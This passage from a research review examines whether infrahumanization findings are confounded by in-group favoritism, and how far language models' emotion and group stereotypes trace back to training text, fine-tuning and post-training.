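| Unmatched | Primary | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| Matched | Secondary | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
| Matched | Primary | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

The unmatched list produced the classic infrahumanization pattern, with a large gap for secondary emotions and almost none for primary ones. With the matched list, Muslims received lower ratings for both kinds of emotion, by nearly the same amount. The team chose the two most extreme lists and tested only one pair of groups, so a typical study may be less distorted. They also write that they have not shown the theory to be false, only that most of the evidence for it cannot rule out favoritism.

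The same problem affects research on the consequences of infrahumanization. Earlier studies found that people are less willing to help others when they attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to them. In *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, Enock and Over (2022) first reproduced this link. They asked 200 right-wing British Christians to rate the emotions of either Christians or Muslims, then say how likely they would be to donate to a food bank run by a church or a mosque.

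Participants were about 0.68 points more willing to help a group for each extra point they gave it for admiration, compassion and empathy, and 0.61 points more willing for each extra point for remorse, grief and guilt. Ratings for rage, anger and panic were not significantly related to willingness to help. These results seem to link humanness with help, but the difference may also arise because compassion and guilt are kinder emotions than rage.

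Three further studies varied humanness and kindness separately. Participants were more willing to help people they thought felt prosocial emotions, and less willing to help people they thought felt antisocial ones, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. In two of these studies, the researchers told participants what the people or groups felt, and the descriptions changed how willing participants were to help. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

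### How defenders of the theory have replied

Defenders of infrahumanization can cite the Canary Islanders who attributed more secondary emotions to their own group than to themselves. This is evidence against familiarity as the explanation, but it does not answer the critics, because the islanders may simply have favored their group.

Research that uses other kinds of words gives the theory more support. In *Beyond secondary emotions*, Viki, Winchester and colleagues tested whether people associate their own group with human-related words and out-groups with animal-related ones. They found this pattern in a reaction-time test, in a pencil-and-paper task and when participants chose words to describe each group. In their last study, participants associated the in-group with human-related words whether the words were positive or negative.

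Bunce and colleagues left studies of this kind out of their count because the words are not emotions. The objection about guilt also applies less directly to these studies, because a word such as "mongrel" does not name a feeling that could be unpleasant to have but make a good impression. However, the studies support the general idea that people see their own group as more human, and provide little evidence about which emotions people attribute to others.

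The criticism also does not apply to some emotion studies. A few used continuous ratings of humanness instead of dividing emotions into two categories, and Bunce and colleagues accept that these do not have the flaw. In another 25 studies, the primary emotions were the more prosocial ones, so favoritism should have worked against infrahumanization.

One of these is a 2011 study of the hormone oxytocin by De Dreu and colleagues. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants who received the hormone saw their own group as more human than the out-group. The word list's bias toward kinder primary emotions makes that result harder to attribute to favoritism. Bunce and colleagues recommend repeating studies like this one.

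The most direct experimental reply, Vaes's *Dehumanization after all*, concerns personality traits. In a separate series of experiments, Enock and other colleagues had found that people do not deny out-groups human traits once the list includes undesirable ones, such as selfishness. Vaes used the same 60 traits but a different method. British participants rated how typical each trait was of British people and of immigrants, how positive it was, and how uniquely human it was.

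For each participant, Vaes calculated the correlation between how typical a trait was of a group and how human it seemed, controlling for how positive the trait was. The average correlation was 0.08 for British people and −0.03 for immigrants. So participants saw the traits they considered typical of their own group as very slightly more human. A second study, which compared humans with robots instead of animals, found a smaller difference.

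Participants also described immigrants more favorably than British people, so a preference for their own group cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that dehumanization can occur without dislike. But the correlations are tiny, and personality traits may work differently from emotions.

Other replies concern a broader critique of dehumanization research that Over published before the emotion experiments. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called the critique an attack on a straw man. They argued that researchers study whether people see some groups as less human than others, and do not claim that people literally believe those groups are not human. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also thought the critique exaggerated what researchers claim, but welcomed some of the questions it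 raised. Over replied in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* that the hypothesis is a family of theories that sometimes conflict.

In their 2026 review, Vaes and colleagues acknowledge that Over exposed an important weakness in measures based on lists of traits or emotions, because a few words can never cover everything that makes people human. They recommend testing words carefully for each group or avoiding words altogether. In some of their own experiments, they recorded electrical activity in the brain while participants looked at human and doll-like faces. Brain responses to the two kinds of face usually differed less when the faces were from an out-group. Experiments that prompt a language model rely on words, so their designers still have to choose the words carefully.

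A recent study with balanced words supports the critics. In *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation* (Hui and Kung, 2026), 235 children in Hong Kong aged 9 to 12 rated imaginary children who did or did not conform to gender norms, and attributed secondary emotions and human traits equally to both groups. In an earlier study by the same researchers, children of this age had openly rated nonconforming children as more animal-like, so the two kinds of measure disagreed here too.

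### A design that separates the explanations

A test can separate infrahumanization from favoritism if it includes both prosocial and antisocial emotions among those that are uniquely human and among those shared with animals. The next table shows the results that different biases would produce. The numbers are invented, and each is the average rating for a person's own group minus the average rating for the other group, on a 100-point scale.

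| Kind of emotion | Examples | Infrahumanization | Favoritism | Both at once | Less feeling of every kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human, prosocial | Hope, humility | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Uniquely human, antisocial | Arrogance, contempt | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared, prosocial | Happiness, love | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared, antisocial | Anger, hostility | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Arrogance and contempt separate the two explanations most clearly, because the predicted gaps have opposite signs. Two calculations then summarize the whole pattern:

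- The humanness effect is the average gap for uniquely human emotions minus the average gap for shared ones. It is 10 for infrahumanization, (10 + 10) / 2 − (0 + 0) / 2, and also 10 when both biases are present. For favoritism alone and for less feeling of every kind, it is 0.
- The kindness effect is the average gap for prosocial emotions minus the average gap for antisocial ones. It is 20 for favoritism, with or without infrahumanization, and 0 in the other two columns.

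The first calculation fails if the word list is unbalanced. Suppose all the uniquely human words are prosocial, like hope, and all the shared ones are antisocial, like anger. Only the first and last rows of the table remain. Someone who shows only favoritism would then have gaps of 10 and −10, and the calculation would give a humanness effect of 20 when the true figure is 0.

### Why the model studies cannot use this test

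None of the model experiments sorted emotions by both humanness and kindness, and most could not have done so with the emotions they used. ISEAR's seven emotions include guilt and shame, as well as anger and disgust, which are antisocial but which people think animals share. They don't include antisocial emotions seen as uniquely human, such as arrogance or contempt. If a model attributed less guilt and more anger to a group, either infrahumanization or favoritism could explain the result.

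Another problem is that the models give only one emotion per event, so each answer of "anger" rules out "guilt." A stereotype about anger can therefore lower the count for guilt even if the model has no particular association between the group and guilt. Participants in the psychology experiments could give high ratings to both.

Hou and colleagues avoided this second problem by having the model rate how strong a given emotion was. But the twelve emotions they used also don't include one that is both unkind and uniquely human.

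Separate scores for each emotion could still be informative. One of the few well-matched lists that Bunce and colleagues found has pride, remorse and shame as the uniquely human emotions, and anger, excitement and pleasure as the others. The model ratings cover a fairly similar set: pride, guilt, shame, anger and joy. Researchers would need to check how prosocial the exact words are, then see whether the gap between groups is wider for the uniquely human emotions.

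Okawa and colleagues' list of 135 emotion words is more promising because it includes jealousy, an unkind emotion that is usually classed as secondary. To test infrahumanization, researchers would have to ask which of those emotions a model attributes to a group when it takes an insider's point of view and when it takes an outsider's.

### Sorting the gender counts by humanness

The counts published by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues allow a rough comparison. If pride, regret and disappointment count as secondary emotions, and anger, fear, sadness and joy as primary ones, then secondary emotions make up 26.2% of the answers for men (12,473 of 47,551) and 22.1% of those for women (10,444 of 47,230). On its own, this difference could suggest that the models were less likely to attribute uniquely human emotions to women.

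The result depends heavily on which emotion words are included. Frustration matters most because it was one of the most common answers and the models gave it to men about 57% more often. It is unclear whether frustration is a primary or secondary emotion, since people might see it as shared with animals or as requiring human plans and expectations. Enock and colleagues and Bunce and colleagues both point out that even happiness has been classified as primary in some studies and secondary in others.

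| Words included | Secondary share for men | Secondary share for women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven words above | 26.2% | 22.1% | 4.1 |
| Frustration added as secondary | 38.4% | 30.9% | 7.5 |
| Frustration added as primary | 21.9% | 19.6% | 2.3 |
| The seven words without pride | 20.8% | 19.7% | 1.0 |
| Guilt and shame added as secondary | 40.1% | 37.2% | 2.9 |
| Guilt and shame added as secondary, frustration as primary | 34.6% | 33.8% | 0.8 |

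Men have a higher share than women in every row, but the gap ranges from less than one point to more than seven. Most of the original gap comes from pride. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attributed pride to men more than seven times as often as to women, so a strong stereotype about one word in one model could account for much of the difference.

The individual emotions also do not fit the theory. Infrahumanization predicts that women would receive less of every secondary emotion and the same amount of each primary one. The models attributed less pride and regret to women, but more disappointment and guilt. They also attributed far less anger to women and more sadness, fear and joy. These shifts in primary emotions lower the share of secondary emotions even where the secondary emotions barely change.

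Favoritism does not fit the results well either. The counts for anger and joy favor women, since anger is antisocial and joy is pleasant. The counts for pride may favor men, but pride can mean either satisfaction with an achievement or something closer to arrogance.

The seven words account for only about 45% of the models' answers, and the rest could change the totals. Even if every answer were counted, there would be no in-group to compare with. A lower share for women would therefore show how the models portray women, but not that men or anyone else see women as less human.

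### Sorting the regional results

One contrast in the nationality results looks more like infrahumanization. The models more often attributed fear and joy, both primary emotions, to Africans, and embarrassment and regret to people in the Western European group. One model also attributed guilt more often to the Western European group. This is roughly what infrahumanization of Africans would look like if the models had learned a Western point of view.

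The other results do not support that reading. Disappointment, which researchers usually class as secondary, was also attributed more often to Africans, and two models linked Asia-Pacific countries with shame. People in those countries would also be an out-group from a Western point of view, so infrahumanization predicts less shame for them. Eastern Europeans were assigned more disgust, a primary emotion, but one model also assigned them more pride.

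Whether the attributed emotions are kind or unkind does not explain the pattern any better. Disgust is antisocial, so attributing it to Eastern Europeans could be a sign of dislike. But the models also attributed more joy to Africans, and the shame they attributed to Asia-Pacific personas is unpleasant but not unkind. A single preference for the West would not produce all of these results, which look more like a separate stereotype for each region.

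The Western perceiver is also an assumption, since a model trained on text from many countries does not necessarily take one point of view. Researchers could test this by asking a model which emotions Germans and Kenyans feel, and having it answer once as a German and once as a Kenyan. Infrahumanization predicts that each persona would attribute more secondary emotions to its own group. If both personas attributed more embarrassment to Germans and more fear to Kenyans, the model would be repeating a stereotype.

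### Stereotyping, favoritism and infrahumanization

Stereotyping best explains the results of the gender, religion and nationality experiments. The results match specific beliefs about groups, such as that men are angry, Buddhists are compassionate and Asians feel shame. Some of these stereotypes involve primary emotions and others secondary ones, so they do not follow the distinction people draw between emotions that animals share and emotions that only humans have. Okawa and colleagues' results also fit stereotyping, but the stereotypes in that study concern how groups interpret other people's emotions.

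Hou and colleagues have the best evidence of a bias toward the in-group, since the models they tested usually rated an emotion as stronger when the perceiver and experiencer shared a group. It is less clear whether this is favoritism in the strict sense. A model that preferred its assigned group would rate that group's anger and disgust as weaker, and the combined scores don't reveal whether the models did this. If they rated every emotion as stronger for the in-group, the result would match the last column of the table of predictions. British Christians showed a similar pattern with the matched word list, giving Muslims lower ratings for both primary and secondary emotions.

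Chen's experiments, in which models divided points between teammates and outsiders, show favoritism more plainly, but they did not involve emotions.

No model experiment has yet isolated infrahumanization, mostly because none has tested for it properly, so the results do not show that models are free of it either. Researchers could test for it properly by keeping Hou and colleagues' pairs of groups but asking models how strongly a typical member of each group feels hope, contempt, happiness and anger, with several words for each kind of emotion. Such a test would be fairly easy to prepare because Bunce and colleagues have released their ratings of 250 words with a free tool for building matched lists.

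They would also need to choose words that the models treat as people do. For example, "schadenfreude" was one of the four uniquely human antisocial words in the 2021 experiments, but Bunce and colleagues advise against it because fewer than 75% of their raters knew it. A language model can probably define the word, but its training data may include it in a narrower range of texts than "anger" or "hope." Using several words of each kind would keep one unusual word from determining the result.

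## How far training text explains the differences

Language models learn from human writing, so the simplest explanation for their stereotypes is that the writing contained them. Three kinds of evidence could support this, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The bias exists in text. This shows only that a model could have learned it, because a stereotype can be common in newspapers or on forums without any particular model having picked it up there.
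- The model matches its training text. If writers link carpentry with men far more than teaching, and the model does so to about the same degree, it probably learned the link from them. But something else could produce the same pattern.
- Changing the text changes the model. If researchers remove certain sentences, train the model again and find less bias, those sentences contributed to it.

Very little of this evidence concerns emotions. Most of it is about related biases, such as dehumanizing language, hostility toward outsiders, and beliefs about which jobs men and women do.

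### Measuring dehumanization in a newspaper

In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) developed measures of dehumanizing language that work on large amounts of text and cover four components of dehumanization that psychologists had described. They applied these measures to New York Times coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015.

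| Component | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | How pleasant the words around a group's name are, and whether verbs put the group in a good or bad light |
| Denial of agency | How often verbs present the group as in control ("searched") or passive ("waited"), and how powerful the words closest to its name are |
| Moral disgust | How close the group's name is to words such as "sin" and "pervert" |
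| Vermin metaphors | How close the group's name is to words such as "rats" and "cockroaches" |

The ratings of pleasantness and power came from a list of 20,000 English words that people had scored from 0 to 1. "Love" is near the top for pleasantness and "nightmare" near the bottom.

Counting words would have missed much of the association with disgust and vermin, because newspapers rarely call people vermin outright. The researchers used word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. If articles often said that members of a group "scurry," the vector for the group's name could move closer to the one for "rats" even if no article compared the group to rats.

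Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The calculation for vermin would then work like this:

- Average the vectors of the vermin words, giving common words more weight. If "rats" appears 300 times and has the vector (2, 4), and "cockroaches" appears 100 times and has (6, 4), the average is (3, 4).
- Calculate the cosine similarity between this average and each group's name, as in the comparison of GPT-3.5's stories. For a group at (0, 5), it is (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.8.
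- For another group at (5, 0), it is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, so the first group's name is closer to vermin.

No particular score counts as dehumanizing. The scores are useful only for comparing words or years, and the researchers used "American" as their main comparison.

### "Gay" and "homosexual"

The newspaper's language about LGBTQ people generally became more positive over the 30 years, but the trend depended on the word. "Gay" moved away from both disgust and vermin. "Homosexual" did not move away from either, and after 2000 it moved slightly closer to disgust. It was also closer to both than "gay" was, while "American" was the farthest from both.

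By 2015, the words closest to "gay" included "couples," "marriage" and "equality," while those closest to "homosexual" included "bestiality," "pedophilia" and "adultery." A model trained on these articles could therefore portray the same people differently depending on which word the prompt used.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the New York Times's style rules. By 2013, the newspaper allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotes and paraphrases. As writers switched to "gay" for neutral mentions, hostile quotes could make up a larger share of the remaining uses of "homosexual," even if attitudes stayed the same.

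Events in the news also affected the results. The words around "gay" were unusually negative in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student, in October 1998. Only three paragraphs in the collection explicitly mentioned the comparison with vermin, and all three criticized it. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot separate a journalist's views from those of the people in the story.

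The two measures of agency also gave conflicting results. Over time, the words closest to "gay" came to suggest more power, but verbs less often presented gay people as in control.

### Political forums and film subtitles

Engelmann and colleagues used the same vector method on text that is closer to language models' training data. Their 2024 dataset contains 247,125 paragraphs from political forums, taken from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers often use to train them. Another 318,179 paragraphs come from film and television subtitles.

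"African," "Russians," "Indian," "Mexican," "Korean" and "Chinese" were all significantly closer than "American" to a set of animal words that includes "rats" and "cockroaches." The names of ethnic groups were not significantly closer to words for moral disgust. "Gay," "lesbian," "queer" and several other labels for sexual minorities were closer than "American" to the disgust words, but not to the animal words.

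Some of these links come from text that isn't insulting. The researchers cite a sentence arguing that cruelty is wrong whether the victim is a chicken or a malnourished person. Words such as "African" and "Indian" also appear in ordinary descriptions of wildlife. The researchers chose paragraphs that contained group names, animal words or disgust words, so the links may be weaker in the rest of the web.

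*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for examining Common Crawl more broadly. The tool finds mentions of demographic groups, then classifies how favorable the language about each group is. But a text can be favorable to a group and still leave out its members' remorse or nostalgia, so neither project shows which emotions web writers attribute to which groups.

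### Models that match their training text

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) compares models with human text on a general bias, the tendency to speak well of "us" and badly of "them." The researchers had 56 models each write about 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are," and used software to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

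In sentences written by models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are," and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are." In human-written sentences from four collections of web text that developers use for training, the figures were 68% and 69%. Most models did not differ significantly from the human average.

This match is fairly loose. "They" can refer to companies or products as well as people, and on many web pages that begin "We are", a business is probably describing itself. Most of the models also had their own mixture of training texts, so the comparison is with web writing in general.

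In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison using OLMo, a model whose developers have published all of its training text. For 220 occupations, they counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the job title, using up to 100,000 documents per occupation. Only 28 appeared more often with female words.

They then had the model write about each occupation and counted the same kinds of words. They measured bias as the average distance from an even split between men and women. This was 0.25 in the training text (equivalent to a 75% to 25% split) and 0.35 in the output of the base model, before any post-training (85% to 15%). Occupations with more male words in the training text also tended to have more in the model's output.

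A match across 220 occupations in the model's own training text is hard to explain by coincidence, so emotion stereotypes plausibly have a similar origin. But Thaler and colleagues did not change the text, so they could not show which documents mattered or how much bias would remain without them.

### When models and people make the same mistakes

In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, both the Black persona and Black participants tended to read fear as anger. It is tempting to conclude that the model learned this from Black writers, but at least three other sources could produce the same match:

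- Other people's writing may describe Black people as quick to see anger.
- The word "Black" may make "anger" more likely in any context, whoever is judging.
- Examples or human ratings in post-training may have introduced the link.

Mistakes that do not depend on the group are even weaker evidence about the influence of training text. For example, when a short description fits both guilt and shame, a model can make the same mistake as a person without having copied it from anyone.

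Human labels also make the differences harder to explain. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) looked at 875 tweets with varying amounts of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. For tweets that used the dialect heavily, the paper treated the labels of African American annotators who know it as the correct answers. SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly found anger in 60% of cases in the dialect and 25% in general American English. GPT models and other models based on BERT also made this mistake more than twice as often in the dialect as in general American English.

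A detector can learn this error from annotators who misunderstand the dialect, even if the tweets themselves contain no stereotype about Black people. To find the cause, researchers would have to replace the labels and retrain the detector, because searching the tweets for biased statements would reveal nothing.

### Training a model on hostile text

The clearest sign that text can cause a bias is a model that changes after further training on that text. In *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse*, Baes, Raszewski and colleagues (2026) studied 10.3 million posts from a forum for incels, or "involuntary celibates." Incels are mostly men who blame women for their lack of romantic relationships.

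The researchers trained BERT further on the posts. BERT can fill in a hidden word, so they gave it the sentence "Women deserve to be ..." with the last word hidden. The table shows the most likely completions before and after training on posts from 2024.

| Original model | Probability | After training on the forum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 13.1% | raped | 56.3% |
| protected | 8.4% | killed | 5.0% |
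| loved | 7.9% | loved | 2.6% |
| respected | 1.9% | destroyed | 1.9% |

The original model gave "raped" a probability of 1.2%, and training on the forum made the word about 47 times as likely. Only the training text changed between the two versions, so it caused the increase.

It is less clear how far the result is specific to women. Baes and colleagues used the sentence mainly to check that the training had worked, and they do not report completions for a version about men. They also extended Mendelsohn and colleagues' measures to the forum posts themselves and found only a small overall difference between words for women and words for men. None of the differences in disgust, likeness to animals or agency was significant.

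The researchers also measured how close each group's names were to 326 terms for thoughts, feelings and perceptions. Women and men had the same average score, so by this measure even the users of this openly misogynistic forum did not clearly deny women a mind. The researchers warn that their methods can miss threats, coded language and new insults for women.

### Removing sentences and training again

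Hu and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence because they removed training text as well as adding it. They first trained versions of GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, which are small and now old models, on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The next table shows how much this increased the bias. Each figure is the percentage by which the odds were higher for one kind of sentence than for the other.

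| Source of the sentences | Positive after "We are" | Negative after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written web text | 68% | 69% |
| Models before training on tweets | 86% | 82% |
| Models after training on tweets | 361% | 550% |

Before it was trained on Republican tweets, one model wrote that "they" were capable of being an agent of change. Afterward, it wrote that "they" were evil Democrats who had failed America.

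The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 seven times, leaving out different parts of the tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us," or half of the negative ones about "them," made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias more. When they removed all of both kinds, the bias fell to about the original model's level or below, and the preference for "us" almost disappeared.

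This shows that specific kinds of sentences caused most of the increase and that praise for the in-group contributes to the bias. A developer who filtered out only hostile or dehumanizing text would therefore leave part of the cause in place. Infrahumanization could work in a similar way if writers describe their own group's hopes and regrets at length and say little about anyone else's.

The researchers trained finished models on one more set of texts because training a model from scratch without biased sentences, which would have been a more direct test, was too expensive. Partisan tweets concentrated at the end of training may influence a model more than the same tweets would if they were mixed into the trillions of words in its main training.

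### What post-training changes

In Hu and colleagues' tests, models with instruction training or human feedback generally showed less hostility toward "them" and less favoritism toward "us." Only the difference in hostility was significant when the researchers compared models of the same size with and without instruction training.

Some bias remained, however. In real conversations with users, the odds of a positive sentence from ChatGPT were 71% higher after "We are," and the odds of a negative one were 40% higher after "They are."

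*A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) has some of the only evidence on emotions. Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models to list 50 characteristics of each of 87 social groups, such as genders, races and occupations, and compared the lists with an earlier survey of people. The table shows how many of the characteristics were about emotion and how positive those were, on a scale from −1 to 1.

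| Source | Share about emotion | How positive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6% | −0.06 |
| Llama 3, before post-training | 7.1% | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.0% | 0.27 |
| Mixtral, after post-training | 5.5% | 0.33 |

The model without post-training was closest to people on both measures. Post-training may therefore make the emotions that models attribute to groups more pleasant and slightly less common. But the models came from three companies, and other differences between them could explain the result. The averages also do not show whether the gaps between groups shrank.

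*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) avoids the first of these problems by following one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through its training. The researchers tested the base model and the version after each of three stages of post-training: learning from example answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from tasks that software can check. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations.

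When the prompt did not give the person's gender, post-training made the model choose a woman more often. The odds of choosing a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The model still mostly chose men for carpenters and mechanics.

The example answers from the first stage do not explain this increase. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. From word counts in the training text alone, one would expect a much smaller change, or one in the opposite direction.

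Post-training also affected how varied the stories were when the prompt did state the gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training then increased the variation in stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage, but increased it in stories about women by at most 0.27. Every later version portrayed women as more alike than men, the reverse of the base model. A researcher who tested only the finished model might wrongly attribute this difference to the original training text.

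Part of the change these comparisons show after the first stage of post-training could come from a change in prompt. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave theirs the opening of a story and asked the later versions to write one. Thaler and colleagues also used different prompts for the two kinds of model, as did Hu and colleagues in most cases.

Other research suggests that the original training usually matters more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on different sets of instructions and found that they mostly kept the biases they started with. However, these biases were reasoning errors like those psychologists have found in people, and stereotypes may respond differently.

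### Refusals, model size and wording

Refusals can make a bias seem to shrink even when the model's associations have not changed. Suppose a base model attributes anger to a group in 30 of 100 events, and those 30 are all insults. After post-training, it refuses to answer on 25 of those insults and responds to everything else as before. Anger now makes up 5 of 75 answers, or 7%, down from 30%. The refusals in the religion experiment could have had a similar effect.

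Model size does not have a consistent effect. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within ten families and found that larger models showed no more favoritism toward "us" and only very slightly more hostility toward "them." In the emotion experiments, the gaps were wider in larger Llama 2 models but narrower in the larger Llama 3.1.

Varying the wording of a prompt can help separate older biases from newer ones. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) asked models 4,442 questions with many possible answers, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly." It asked each question 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

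The score is the share of direct answers that gave the model's favorite, multiplied by the share of answers to reworded questions that gave it again. After the first stage of post-training, OLMo 3 chose the monarch butterfly 100% of the time when asked directly and 93% of the time when the question was reworded, for a score of 0.93. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but only 13% after rewording, for a score of 0.10.

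Preferences that stayed the same when questions were reworded were mostly present before post-training, appearing in 9.8% of questions for the base model and 12.6% for the final version. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions. The highest-scoring preferences matched the base model's favorite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the lowest-scoring ones.

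Researchers could use the same method to study emotions, although the questions were not about social groups. If a model attributed anger to men in many differently worded situations, the link would more likely come from the original training than if it appeared only with one persona instruction. The gender experiment used three similar instructions, which are too few to tell whether its results come from the original training.

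OLMo 3's developers have published the training data for each stage, so Vo and colleagues also tried to find the individual examples behind the model's preferences. They succeeded in some cases. When asked for a random number, the base model most often gave 1, and the later switch to 42 matches a training example in which a user asks for a random number and the answer is 42. But they could not trace most preferences to a single example, and they think these come from patterns spread over many texts.

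No study seems to have traced an emotion stereotype about a social group to its training documents in this way. The link between men and anger is probably spread over a great many sentences, many of them unremarkable on their own. Finding its source would mean changing thousands of sentences at once and retraining the model, as Hu and colleagues did with the tweets.
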